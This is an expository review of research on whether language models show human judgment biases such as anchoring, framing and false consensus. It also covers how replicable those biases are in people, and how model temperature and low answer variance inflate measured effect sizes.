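# Which Human Judgment Biases Appear in Language Models, and Which Do Not

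## How a judgment bias is measured in people and in language models

A judgment bias is a systematic error in estimating, predicting or choosing, which means that many people err in the same direction on many occasions. Psychologists have been cataloguing such errors since the early 1970s. In the last few years, researchers have begun giving the psychologists' tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. The models make some of the same errors as people, avoid others, and make a few in the opposite direction.

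*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Before each question, the experimenter spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participants. The participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw a 10 and 45 in groups that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The spin carried no information about the United Nations, so the groups should have given roughly the same answer. Psychologists call this pull toward an arbitrary starting number anchoring.

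Researchers can test a language model for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgment, by asking it the same question with and without such a number. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that put the model in the role of a manager. In one, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company chooses what share of a resource to spend on promoting a new service package, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. A second version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers each version in a separate call, with no memory of the other. In 19 of the 20 models, the answers moved, on average, in the same direction as people's do.

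### Heuristics, biases and the standard behind them

Tversky and Kahneman traced errors like this one to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work. In their example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This usually works because distant things look hazier, but on a foggy day it makes everything seem farther away than it is. A bias is the predictable error that a heuristic produces. They described three heuristics for judgments under uncertainty: rating probability by resemblance to a stereotype, rating frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and adjusting from a starting number, usually by too little.

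To call an answer biased, a researcher needs a normative standard, a rule that determines what the unbiased answer would be. Sometimes the standard is mathematical. Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. The standard here is Bayes' rule, which gives the odds after reading a sketch as the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. That strength is unknown, but it is the same for both sets of participants, so it cancels when one set's odds are divided by the other's. Participants who heard there were 70 engineers should therefore have given odds (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high as those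 who heard there were 30. The two sets of participants gave nearly identical probabilities.

Because of the cancelling trick, almost every test of bias uses two versions of a question. There is no correct share of a budget to spend on social media, but an irrelevant 87 should not change the share the manager prefers. In most tests, the standard is therefore that both versions get the same answer, and any systematic difference is the bias. (The test with engineers and lawyers is an exception, because the answers should have differed and people's did not.) Even researchers who insist on correct answers use two versions. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a bias as a systematic departure from a computable answer, but still tests the model on every item with and without the biasing element, to find out how the model answers when that element is absent.

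These measurements depend on using the right standard, which is open to dispute. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that some well-known "errors" are sensible answers to a different question from the one the experimenter had in mind. Words such as "probable" have several everyday meanings, and people reasonably assume that the details in a question are relevant. A participant who reads a question that way and answers it well can still be scored as biased.

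Anchoring shows why this objection matters. Someone who asks "more than 87%?" normally has some reason for picking 87. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that inference by spinning the wheel in plain view. The telecommunications prompt gives no sign that its number is random, so a manager who took it as a hint about what the company expects would not obviously be irrational. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) raises a related worry about tests that ask for estimates of invented quantities, where the anchor is the only information in the prompt and using it may be the best anyone could do. One remedy is to vary where the number comes from. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), the same high or low number appears once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source.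 Moving toward the number is good practice when the source is reliable, but much harder to defend when it is random. Gigerenzer's objection therefore doesn't invalidate all such tests, but researchers have to show for each one that the two versions call for the same answer.

### The signed bias score

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores each item with a formula that keeps track of direction:

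s = k × (mean under treatment − mean under control) / (n − 1)

The control is the plain version of the question, and the treatment is the version with the manipulation. The answer scale has n points, so the largest possible shift is n − 1. The factor k is +1 if the manipulation pushes people up the scale and −1 if it pushes them down, so a positive score always means the model shifted in the same direction as people. For example, if a model's average answer on a 7-point scale is 3.2 under control and 4.4 under treatment, and k = +1, then the score s is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2. The manipulation moved the model's average answer by a fifth of the length of the scale, in the same direction as people's. If the two means were swapped, s would be −0.2.

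The same idea applies to choices between two options. If the options are coded 0 and 1, n − 1 equals 1, so the score is the share choosing the target option under treatment minus the share choosing it under control. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses both forms, one for scales and one for choices.

Scores from different studies are not always in the same units. In its usual form, the formula of Malberg and colleagues divides the difference between two answers by the larger answer, while Kraishan's divides it by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.5 with the first formula and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14, but Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 for both.

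If a model's score is reliably positive, the bias has transferred from people to the model. A reliably negative score is a reversal, meaning that the manipulation shifts the model's answers in the opposite direction from people's. The bias is absent if the score is close to zero, but showing this takes more evidence than people tend to assume, because a small or noisy study can also miss a real shift. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) therefore counted a model as unaffected only if the entire 95% confidence interval around its shift lay within a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points. It recorded other results as inconclusive unless the shift was clearly large.

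Amplification, where a bias transfers and is stronger than in people, is the hardest outcome to establish because it requires a human figure from a comparable test. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same risky choices to six models and 198 students, describing outcomes as things saved or as things lost. The change of wording shifted the models' choices by 27 to 79 points and the students' by 19 in the nearest matching condition. This gap is not clear evidence of amplification, because the models saw every topic in both wordings, while the students saw each topic in only one and always met the "saved" scenarios first. The effect of wording on the students therefore can't be separated from the effects of order and subject matter.

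Some studies drop the sign and report only how far answers moved, which can mislead. A model at +0.3 and a model at −0.3 then look equally biased, although correcting for the human error would improve the first model's answers and make the second's worse. Kraishan found that scores averaged over six biases were negative for all seven models tested, which unsigned scores could not have shown. Counting "bias-resistant" answers has a similar problem. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that models gave answers consistent with the human bias between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time, but a count like this would treat a model as resistant even if its answers moved far in the opposite direction.

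Unsigned scores also make noise look like bias. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked its answers at random. Its signed scores correctly averaged about zero, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any real model in the study. Signed averages can hide bias, because items with opposite effects cancel out. It seems best to keep the sign and look at the items separately before averaging.

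### How language models are trained

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of text. The model can learn the patterns in this text, including those that reflect human errors of judgment. It can also learn from textbooks that describe those errors and explain how to avoid them.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it, first on examples of instructions carried out well and usually also on people's choices between pairs of answers. Fine-tuning is therefore a second way that human judgment influences the model, through the preferences of the people who write the examples and rate the answers.

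Reasoning models receive further training to write out intermediate steps before they answer, largely through rewards for correct results on problems with checkable solutions. Users can often request a limit on the length of this reasoning, but changing the limit may not change how much a model reasons. Kraishan counted the tokens that models produced and found that GPT-5.1 wrote between 116 and 118 on average whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, while DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lower limit in 79% of calls. A study that reports only the requested limit may therefore be comparing nearly identical amounts of reasoning.

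### What changes when the participant is a model

Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because the same model can answer both versions of a question in separate conversations, without the first affecting the second. A person who sees both versions may notice what is being tested, so psychologists often give each version to a separate group and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

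Models usually choose their words partly at random, and *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) notes that the same model can answer an identical question differently when asked again. A hundred answers from one model are still closer to one participant questioned a hundred times than to a hundred participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that treating the answers as if they came from independent people inflates the risk of false positives, and that models' answers often vary less than people's. Kraishan made 12,350 calls but used only 30 vignettes, five for each bias, and treated the vignette, not the call, as the unit of statistical analysis. Under this stricter approach, one bias with a very large average shift did not reach significance because the size of the shift varied too much among its five vignettes.

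Bose found a stranger version of the problem when testing for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. In the experiment, participants state a preference and guess how common it is, and their guess is compared with the true share. When the "others" are repeated samples of the same model, nearly all of them agree, so an ordinary guess of a modest majority is far too low. The scores showed the reverse of the effect, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, which Bose attributes to the lack of a population.

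A model may also be repeating what it has read about an experiment, because the classic vignettes appear in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of web pages, usually with the results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall the items of widely used psychological questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a target score. The paper did not cover bias tests, but there is little reason to think models are less likely to have memorized the famous vignettes.

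Bose tested for this by varying two things independently. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. One experiment was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and often go along with it. When the prompt named the experiment and told the model to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version and 4% on the invented one. This is roughly what one would expect if the model were recalling a particular study, but Llama models also made more mistakes on the invented task when working alone, which makes the comparison less clear. gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. With the name and no instruction about personality, it conformed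 in 83% of textbook trials.

Using new content helps rule out memorized answers, but it cannot rule out that the model has learned how such experiments are supposed to turn out and reproduces that result with unfamiliar material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that human-like answers to familiar scenarios give little assurance of human-like answers to scenarios that differ in small but important ways.

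Refusals can also distort results. In an experiment on favouritism between arbitrary groups, Bose found that gpt-oss-120B declined to answer in up to 24% of trials, and that the refusal rate differed sharply between the conditions being compared. The remaining answers are therefore a selected sample, which can skew the comparison in an unknown direction. Bose's software at first classified these refusals as unreadable output because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

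Trivial changes in wording can affect a model's answers more than the experimental manipulation does, which is perhaps the most awkward difficulty in measuring bias. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a case in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. It also cites other research in which format changes alone shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway tram to save lives, and found that most models answered an equivalent retelling inconsistently with the classic version. The order of the options also matters, so careful studies shuffle or reverse it.

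A useful check is to measure how much answers change when only irrelevant details of a question change. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to sway people, such as asking whether a country should "forbid" something or "not allow" it. They also made copies that differed only by a few typos or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found not to affect people's answers. All nine models changed their answers significantly on at least some of the misspelled copies, including models that had not responded to the wording that sways people.

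## Which judgment biases replicate in people, and how widely

We can say that a language model shares a human bias only if we know that people have it, and much of psychology is less certain than textbooks suggest. Many classic experiments were small, and journals have long preferred positive results, so an effect that appeared once by luck could enter the literature and stay there. Psychologists check for this through replication, repeating a study with new participants to see whether its effect appears again. Two unusually large replication projects, Many Labs 1 and Many Labs 2, tested several of the best-known judgment biases.

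### The two Many Labs projects

In Many Labs 1, reported in *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. To keep the procedure the same at every site, participants completed the tasks in a web browser, mostly in random order. Ten effects replicated consistently. An eleventh, in which imagining an encounter with a stranger from another group reduces prejudice, showed up only weakly, and the other two did not appear.

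*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated tests of 28 effects with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each effect was tested in about half of the samples. Reviewers examined the procedures before data collection, and several of the original authors advised on which participants and conditions would give the fairest test. Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated, meaning that the result pointed the same way as the original and was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

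Both projects report most effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. In one Many Labs 2 task, for example, participants imagined a goodbye gift from a friend. In the original prices, it was either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50 or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The scarf group rated the friend's generosity at 5.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the coat group at 4.61, although the coat cost more. The standard deviation within the groups was about 1.14, so d is 0.89 / 1.14, or 0.78. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

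Dividing by the spread makes d a poor way to compare people with language models, because the models' answers often vary so little that even a tiny shift can produce a very large d.

### How the judgment biases fared

Only some of the 41 tests concern judgment biases. Others are about political attitudes or cultural knowledge, and a few have no agreed right answer. For example, people are much more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. That difference was larger in Many Labs 2 than in the original study (d = 1.75 versus 1.45), but philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.

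The judgment biases in Many Labs 1 replicated well. In the anchoring test, participants received a number that was clearly too high or too low before estimating a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born each day in the United States. Estimates shifted toward that number on all four questions in all 36 samples. The effects (d = 1.17 to 2.42) were larger than the original 0.93, but the original study used a different design and its figure is an average over 15 questions. The effects may be strong partly because participants were given the number as information about the quantity itself.

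Gain-loss framing, where people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, replicated at about half its original size, with a d of 0.60. A version of the gambler's fallacy also replicated. Participants imagined entering a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. Those who imagined three sixes guessed that he had been rolling for longer than those who imagined two sixes and a three, although the outcome of a roll is unrelated to how many came before it. The sunk cost effect was much smaller, with a d of 0.27. People said they were somewhat more likely to sit through a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The original estimate was 0.23, which was not firmly distinguishable from zero.

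Many Labs 1 also tested some effects of how a question is asked. People are less willing to say that their country should "forbid" speeches against democracy than to say that it should not "allow" them, and this gap was far larger in the replication (d = 1.96) than in the 1941 study (d = 0.65). How much television people reported watching depended on whether the answer options covered low or high amounts. People also agreed more with a quotation when told it came from George Washington than when told it came from Osama bin Laden.

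The strongest judgment bias in Many Labs 2 was correspondence bias, the tendency to infer people's attitudes from their behaviour even when the situation explains it. Participants read an essay about the death penalty and learned that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. They still rated the writer's support for the death penalty at 10.98 on a 15-point scale when the essay was favourable, and at 4.45 when it was unfavourable. The false consensus effect was also large. In a supermarket scenario, people who chose the first of two options thought 69% of others would do the same, while people who chose the second thought only 43% would choose the first.

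Other effects replicated but were smaller. Tversky and Kahneman found that 68% of people would travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a cheap item, but only 29% would for an expensive one. The replication found 49% and 32%. The effect for tempting fate, the belief that a professor is more likely to call on a student who hasn't done the reading, fell from an effect size (d) of 0.39 to 0.18.

Four of the judgment effects in Many Labs 2 failed to replicate, including one that psychologists also call anchoring, although the number was only part of a product's name. In the original study, people predicted that a phone called the P97 would make a larger share of its sales in the United States than an otherwise identical phone called the P17 (58.1% against 51.9%). In the replication, which asked about the participants' own region, the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%, and the difference was not significant.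 The original researchers had worried that the digits on a keyboard might interfere, so 11 sites ran the task on paper, where the small difference went the other way. People's estimates shift a great deal when they are given a number as a starting point, but a number that just happens to be nearby seems to have no measurable effect. A model whose answer shifts because of a stray number in the prompt is therefore showing an effect that people have not reliably shown.

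Two of the other failed replications found small effects in the opposite direction. In one, participants played jurors in a custody case between an average parent and a parent with more extreme good and bad points. In the original study, 64% of those asked to award custody chose the extreme parent, and so did 55% of those asked to deny it. These figures should add up to 100%, because denying custody to one parent means giving it to the other. They added up to 119%, supposedly because people look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting. In Many Labs 2 the figures were 45.5% and 47.6%, which add up to 93%. In the other study, participants chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. The kiss was expected to become more popular when both prizes were unlikely, but it became slightly less popular.

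The fourth failed replication tested the claim that people find two countries more alike when the less prominent one comes first, as in "Mexico and the United States". The order made no difference among 3,549 new participants.

### The priming effects that failed

Both of the outright failures in Many Labs 1 were priming effects, in which an incidental cue is supposed to shift a later, unrelated judgment. In one study, participants guessed the time of day in four photographs. For half of the participants, two of the photographs contained an American flag. The original study reported that the flag made Americans' political answers more conservative, with a d of 0.50. In the replication, d was 0.03 among nearly 4,900 people in the American samples. The other study placed a faint picture of $100 bills behind a page of questions, which was supposed to make people more approving of the social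 system. The d was 0.80 in the original and −0.02 in the replication.

Many Labs 2 also found that unscrambling sentences about heat did not make people more worried about global warming, and that copying out a story about sabotaging a colleague did not make soap and other cleaning products more attractive. The original cleansing study had 27 participants and a d of 1.02, while the replication had 7,001 participants and a d of 0.00. In a related test, people did expect slightly less cooperation in a water shortage when the text called everyone "consumers" instead of "individuals", but d dropped from 0.87 in the original study to 0.12.

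The Many Labs teams tested some versions of the common defense that priming effects depend on delicate conditions, which a large online study can easily spoil. Neither the flag nor the money prime had any effect on participants who did that task first, before other tasks could interfere. The original flag researchers had suggested three characteristics of participants that might matter, such as how strongly they identified as American, but none made a clear difference. The heat effect also did not appear when the analysis included only sites that used English, where translation could not have weakened the cue.

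A similar dispute followed an earlier project that repeated 100 psychology findings and succeeded less than 40% of the time. Critics blamed small samples and a failure to follow expert advice. According to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020), a team of 171 researchers tested this explanation by redoing replications, and the results suggested that poor replication did not cause the failures. A flag may still change political opinions in some setting, but flag priming is not an established fact about people. A language model that became more conservative after a mention of a flag would match a published claim about people, but probably not how people actually behave.

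### Classic judgment findings and the rest of social science

The Many Labs success rates are a poor guide to judgment research in general, because the first team favoured short tasks with two conditions and neither team picked its effects at random. A project led by Gilad Feldman at the University of Hong Kong is a better guide. Students repeated classic studies of judgment and decision-making, and preregistered their plans before the data came in. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) lists 23 clear successes (59%), 3 partial successes, 6 inconclusive results and 7 likely failures by May of that year. Two months earlier, Feldman had reported 14 successes out of 21. If none of the earlier verdicts changed, only half of the 18 replications that finished in between were clear successes.

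The team has since completed more than 120 replications, including tests of status quo bias, omission bias and the Linda problem, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. Other researchers have repeated the main experiments behind prospect theory. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) compared results with forecasts for 28 of the team's replications, begun in 2019 and 2020. The original findings replicated in 16 of the 28, or 57%. The original articles were influential, with a median of 1,039 citations, and the new samples were large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

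The forecasters, recruited largely through researchers' mailing lists and social media, expected a success rate of 70% when they traded on a prediction market and 65% when they answered a survey. With either method they were right about 18 of the 28 studies, which is not much better than guessing. The count uses only one key result per article, and for some articles the overall verdict in the full replication report was different.

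The best comparison for the social sciences as a whole is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers that had appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test of significance, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The rates for psychology, business and economics, the fields with more than 20 papers each, were between 42.5% and 49%. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The rate depended heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions they tried.

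Classic judgment findings therefore seem to replicate slightly more often than social science findings in general, but the evidence for a difference is thin. With 16 successes out of 28, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The projects also differed in that Feldman's team chose famous articles, while Tyner and colleagues started from a random sample and repeated the studies that proved feasible. Belonging to judgment research is only weak evidence that a particular finding will hold. Anchoring and false consensus are credible because direct tests with thousands of people found both effects.

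### Do the biases hold across countries?

In the Many Labs studies, effect sizes usually depended little on who took part. In Many Labs 1, the effect being tested accounted for about 75% of the variation in effect sizes, and the sample accounted for about 0.5%. Many Labs 2 compared samples from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) with samples from less WEIRD ones, and found mostly small differences. For example, the original study of correspondence bias had found a much stronger effect in Americans than in Japanese participants, but in Many Labs 2 the effect was about the same in the WEIRD samples (d = 1.81) and the less WEIRD ones (d = 1.84).

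Critics doubt that Many Labs 2 could have detected cultural differences. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, point out that 39% of the participants were in the United States. The rest came mostly from universities, where people in different countries tend to resemble one another. The project also scored countries on each letter of the WEIRD acronym and split them into two groups at the average, although the acronym began as a way to raise awareness, not as a theory of culture. The split grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay.

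To find out what such a design could detect, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated it with effects that shrink as countries become culturally more distant from the United States:

d(country) = d(US) × (1 − c × D / Dmax)

D is a country's cultural distance from the United States, calculated from answers to the World Values Survey, and Dmax is the largest such distance. c sets how much cultural distance reduces the effect, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the effect vanishes in the most distant country). If c is 0.5, an effect of 0.5 in the United States falls to 0.25 in the most distant country.

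The simulated projects had little power to detect such differences. Distances worldwide reach about 0.3, but 91% of the Many Labs 2 samples were below 0.15. In a rough calculation with 0.3 as the maximum distance and c at 0.5, the same effect would be 0.375 in a sample at 0.15, only 0.125 below the American figure. The samples averaged about 120 people, so each estimate of d has a standard error of around 0.18. Combining samples reduces the error, but few of the samples came from distant countries.

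The critics then reanalysed the real data with this continuous measure of distance. The effects of culture grew slightly, but the conclusions of Many Labs 2 did not change much. The data contain too little cultural variety to show which side is right.

Averaging across groups can also mislead. In one of the tasks, participants placed either a rich or a poor person on a map of an imaginary city. Americans tended to put the rich person further north than the poor one (d = 1.03), while people in Hong Kong tended to put the rich person further south (d = −0.55), where wealth is concentrated in their own city. Both groups were apparently guessing from the places they knew, but averaging their results would make this habit look weaker than it is.

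In *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues (2023) tested 4,958 people in 27 countries and 22 languages for ten biases in financial choices, including loss aversion, framing and neglect of base rates. They mainly wanted to learn whether people who had escaped poverty were less biased than people who had stayed poor, and found that they were not. Rates of bias ranged from 28.2% for temporal discounting (giving too little weight to later rewards) to 70% for avoiding options with unknown odds. The average participant showed about three of the biases, and having one poorly predicted having another.

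Ruggeri and colleagues also report no significant differences between countries, but this deserves some caution because their own regression results imply that about 64% of low-income Americans chose in a loss-averse way, against about 4% of low-income Greeks. For temporal discounting, the figures are 27% for the United States and 66% for Turkey. The Turkish result makes some sense, since earlier research found steeper discounting in countries with extreme inflation. The Greek result is so odd, and comes from so few people, that a problem with the wording seems as likely as a real difference.

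Some of the items were also weak tests. One asked whether people preferred a draw with 1 winning ticket out of 10 or one with 10 out of 100. The chances are identical, so neither answer is a mistake, and the even split in answers could mean that people picked at random. The sample was far from representative, since 78.8% of participants had completed higher education. The study is decent evidence that familiar biases turn up in many countries, but much weaker evidence that they are equally common everywhere.

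A smaller study suggests that how widely a bias replicates depends on the kind of decision. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues tested 561 people in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (2024). When people learn from experience what an option pays, they judge it partly by the alternatives presented with it, which can lead them to choose a worse option later. This effect appeared in all 11 countries. Risk aversion, measured with written descriptions of lotteries, differed significantly between countries. Anlló and colleagues conclude that culture influences choices from descriptions more than choices from experience. This matters for the Many Labs evidence because nearly all of its judgment tasks were written descriptions, as are most tests of language models.

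A more basic objection is that these projects use the same stripped-down puzzles in every country. Bennis (2025), in *Culture-bound heuristics*, argues from four case studies that real decisions are often inseparable from the beliefs, practices and people around them. If so, experiments that remove this context may misidentify both the mental shortcut and the error, and testing in more countries would not fix this. Bennis recommends studying how people in a given culture make a type of decision before comparing cultures. The argument is plausible, but four cases can't show how many of the standard biases it applies to.

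So far, the stronger biases seem to be common among educated people with internet access in many countries, but much less is known about everyone else. This gap may matter less than usual for a comparison with language models, because the better-studied group probably wrote a disproportionate share of the models' training text.

### Robust, fragile and failed biases

The figures below come from Many Labs 1 and Many Labs 2. A bias counts as robust if it was significant overall and in more than half of the samples, and as fragile if it was significant overall but in no more than half of them. It failed if it had no significant overall effect in the original direction. A well-established effect can still be fragile if it is small. The sunk cost effect, for example, is as large as the original study reported, but too small to show up reliably in a sample of about a hundred people.

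| Bias | Original d | Replication d | Samples with a significant effect | Status in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number given before an estimate | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% | Robust |
| "Forbid" versus "not allow" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% | Robust |
| Correspondence bias | 2.47 (Americans) | 1.82 | 100% | Robust |
| False consensus (two scenarios) | 0.99 and 0.80 | 1.18 and 0.95 | 100% and 93% | Robust |
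| Cheaper gift seems more generous | 0.69 | 0.78 | 89% | Robust |
| Gambler's fallacy about past rolls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% | Robust |
| Gain-loss framing | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% | Robust |
| Range of answer options | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% | Robust |
| Same saving, cheap or expensive item | 1.08 | 0.40 | 45% | Fragile |
| Agreement depends on who said it | Not available | 0.32 | 47% | Fragile |
| Sunk cost | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% | Fragile |
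| Tempting fate | 0.39 | 0.18 | 25% | Fragile |
| Anchoring on a number in a product name | 0.30 | 0.04 | 5% | Failed |
| Order of countries in similarity ratings | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0% | Failed |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% | Failed |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% | Failed |
| Heat priming | 0.31 | −0.03 | 5% | Failed |
| Emotional prizes gain appeal when unlikely | 0.74 | −0.08 | 2% | Failed, slight reversal |
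| Choosing versus rejecting | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2% | Failed, slight reversal |

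## How many published psychology effects language models reproduce

Several teams have run whole collections of published experiments on language models. In the largest of these projects, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 156 scenario-based experiments from leading social science journals on three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3). Depending on the model, they reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects, where one factor makes a difference on its own, but only 46 to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Success rates were also lower for experiments about race, gender and ethics. An earlier version of the project, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, tested only GPT-4, on 154 experiments with 618 main effects and 138 interactions, which gives a rough idea of how many results these percentages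 are based on.

Human replications rarely reproduce as many as 73 to 81% of original effects, which is a reason for suspicion. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68 to 83% of the time, about as often as they matched an effect that people had shown. The matches still carry some information, because a match also requires the effect to go in the original direction. A model that produced significant results 80% of the time but in random directions would match only about 40% of the original effects. The models therefore seem to be good at predicting the direction of an effect but poor at predicting whether there is one. Some of the original null results were probably real effects that the studies missed because their samples were small. Cui and colleagues suggest that models' cleaner data might detect these, but this is unlikely to explain most of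 them.

The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones when Cui and colleagues compared them as Fisher Z values, a rescaling of correlations. A correlation of 0.2 in people would be roughly 0.38 to 0.54 in the models.

Results in marketing research are similar. Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, repeated 45 experiments from 14 papers that the *Journal of Marketing* published between January 2023 and May 2024. They created one persona for each original participant, 19,447 in all, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer as each persona after seeing the original text, pictures or video. The personas reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). With so few interactions, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 48%. Interactions are probably harder to reproduce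 because each is a difference between two differences, so a model has to get the relative size of two effects right, and models tend to get sizes wrong.

Larger models reproduce more published effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine experiments in operations management, the study of how firms run their production and stock. It reports that the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed on six of them, while the version with 72 billion reproduced seven. Nearly all of the 11 models tested failed on at least one experiment, most often one about how waiting times affect what people buy.

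Other projects measure success by correlation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 nationally representative survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 predicted the results at least as well as human forecasters did on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation closer to 0.5 for the experiments of Cui and colleagues, and adds that the models overestimated effects in both projects. A high correlation doesn't rule out overestimation, since the correlation would be 1 even if every simulated effect were exactly three times the human one.

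### Why near-identical answers inflate effect sizes

Models often give nearly the same answer every time, and this alone can produce very large effect sizes. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers, so it grows as the answers become more alike, even if the averages don't change. In the Many Labs 2 gift task, people rated the giver of a scarf 0.89 points more generous than the giver of a coat, for a d of 0.78. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave the task to text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, and found a d of 9.25. If the gap between its average ratings was also 0.89 points, a standard deviation of about 0.10 would produce that d.

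The small spread in a model's answers also affects significance tests. Suppose a change of wording moves a model's average rating by 0.02 points and the standard deviation is 0.1. Then d is 0.2, and with 500 answers to each version the shift is significant (t is about 3.2). With people's standard deviation of 1.14 on the gift task, the same shift would give a d of 0.02 and would almost certainly not be significant in a study of that size. This may explain why many of the null results in Cui and colleagues' collection became significant with models.

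How much a model's answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. If option i has the raw score z(i), the model picks it with probability

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(k) / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the options k. With two options whose raw scores differ by 2, the model picks the favourite 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5, and practically always at 0.1.

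Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, varied the temperature in 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies. They collected 1,000 answers per setup from GPT-4o and from three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, the effect size (d) exceeded 4 in 12 cases. The largest was for the finding that people call harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones. The effect has a d of 1.75 in people, but GPT-4o's was 21.55 at a temperature of 0.5 and 10.39 at 1.0. Raising the temperature further helps little, because the answers start to become nonsense. At 1.5, Qwen and Mistral each had only five usable studies left.

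Temperature can change the direction of a result. On the tempting-fate question, about whether a professor is more likely to call on an unprepared student, GPT-4o showed the human effect at a temperature of 0.5 (d = 0.18) and the opposite effect at 1.0 (d = −0.17). Both results were highly significant, so a researcher who tested only one of these temperatures would have confidently reported either that GPT-4o reproduces the human effect or that it reverses it.

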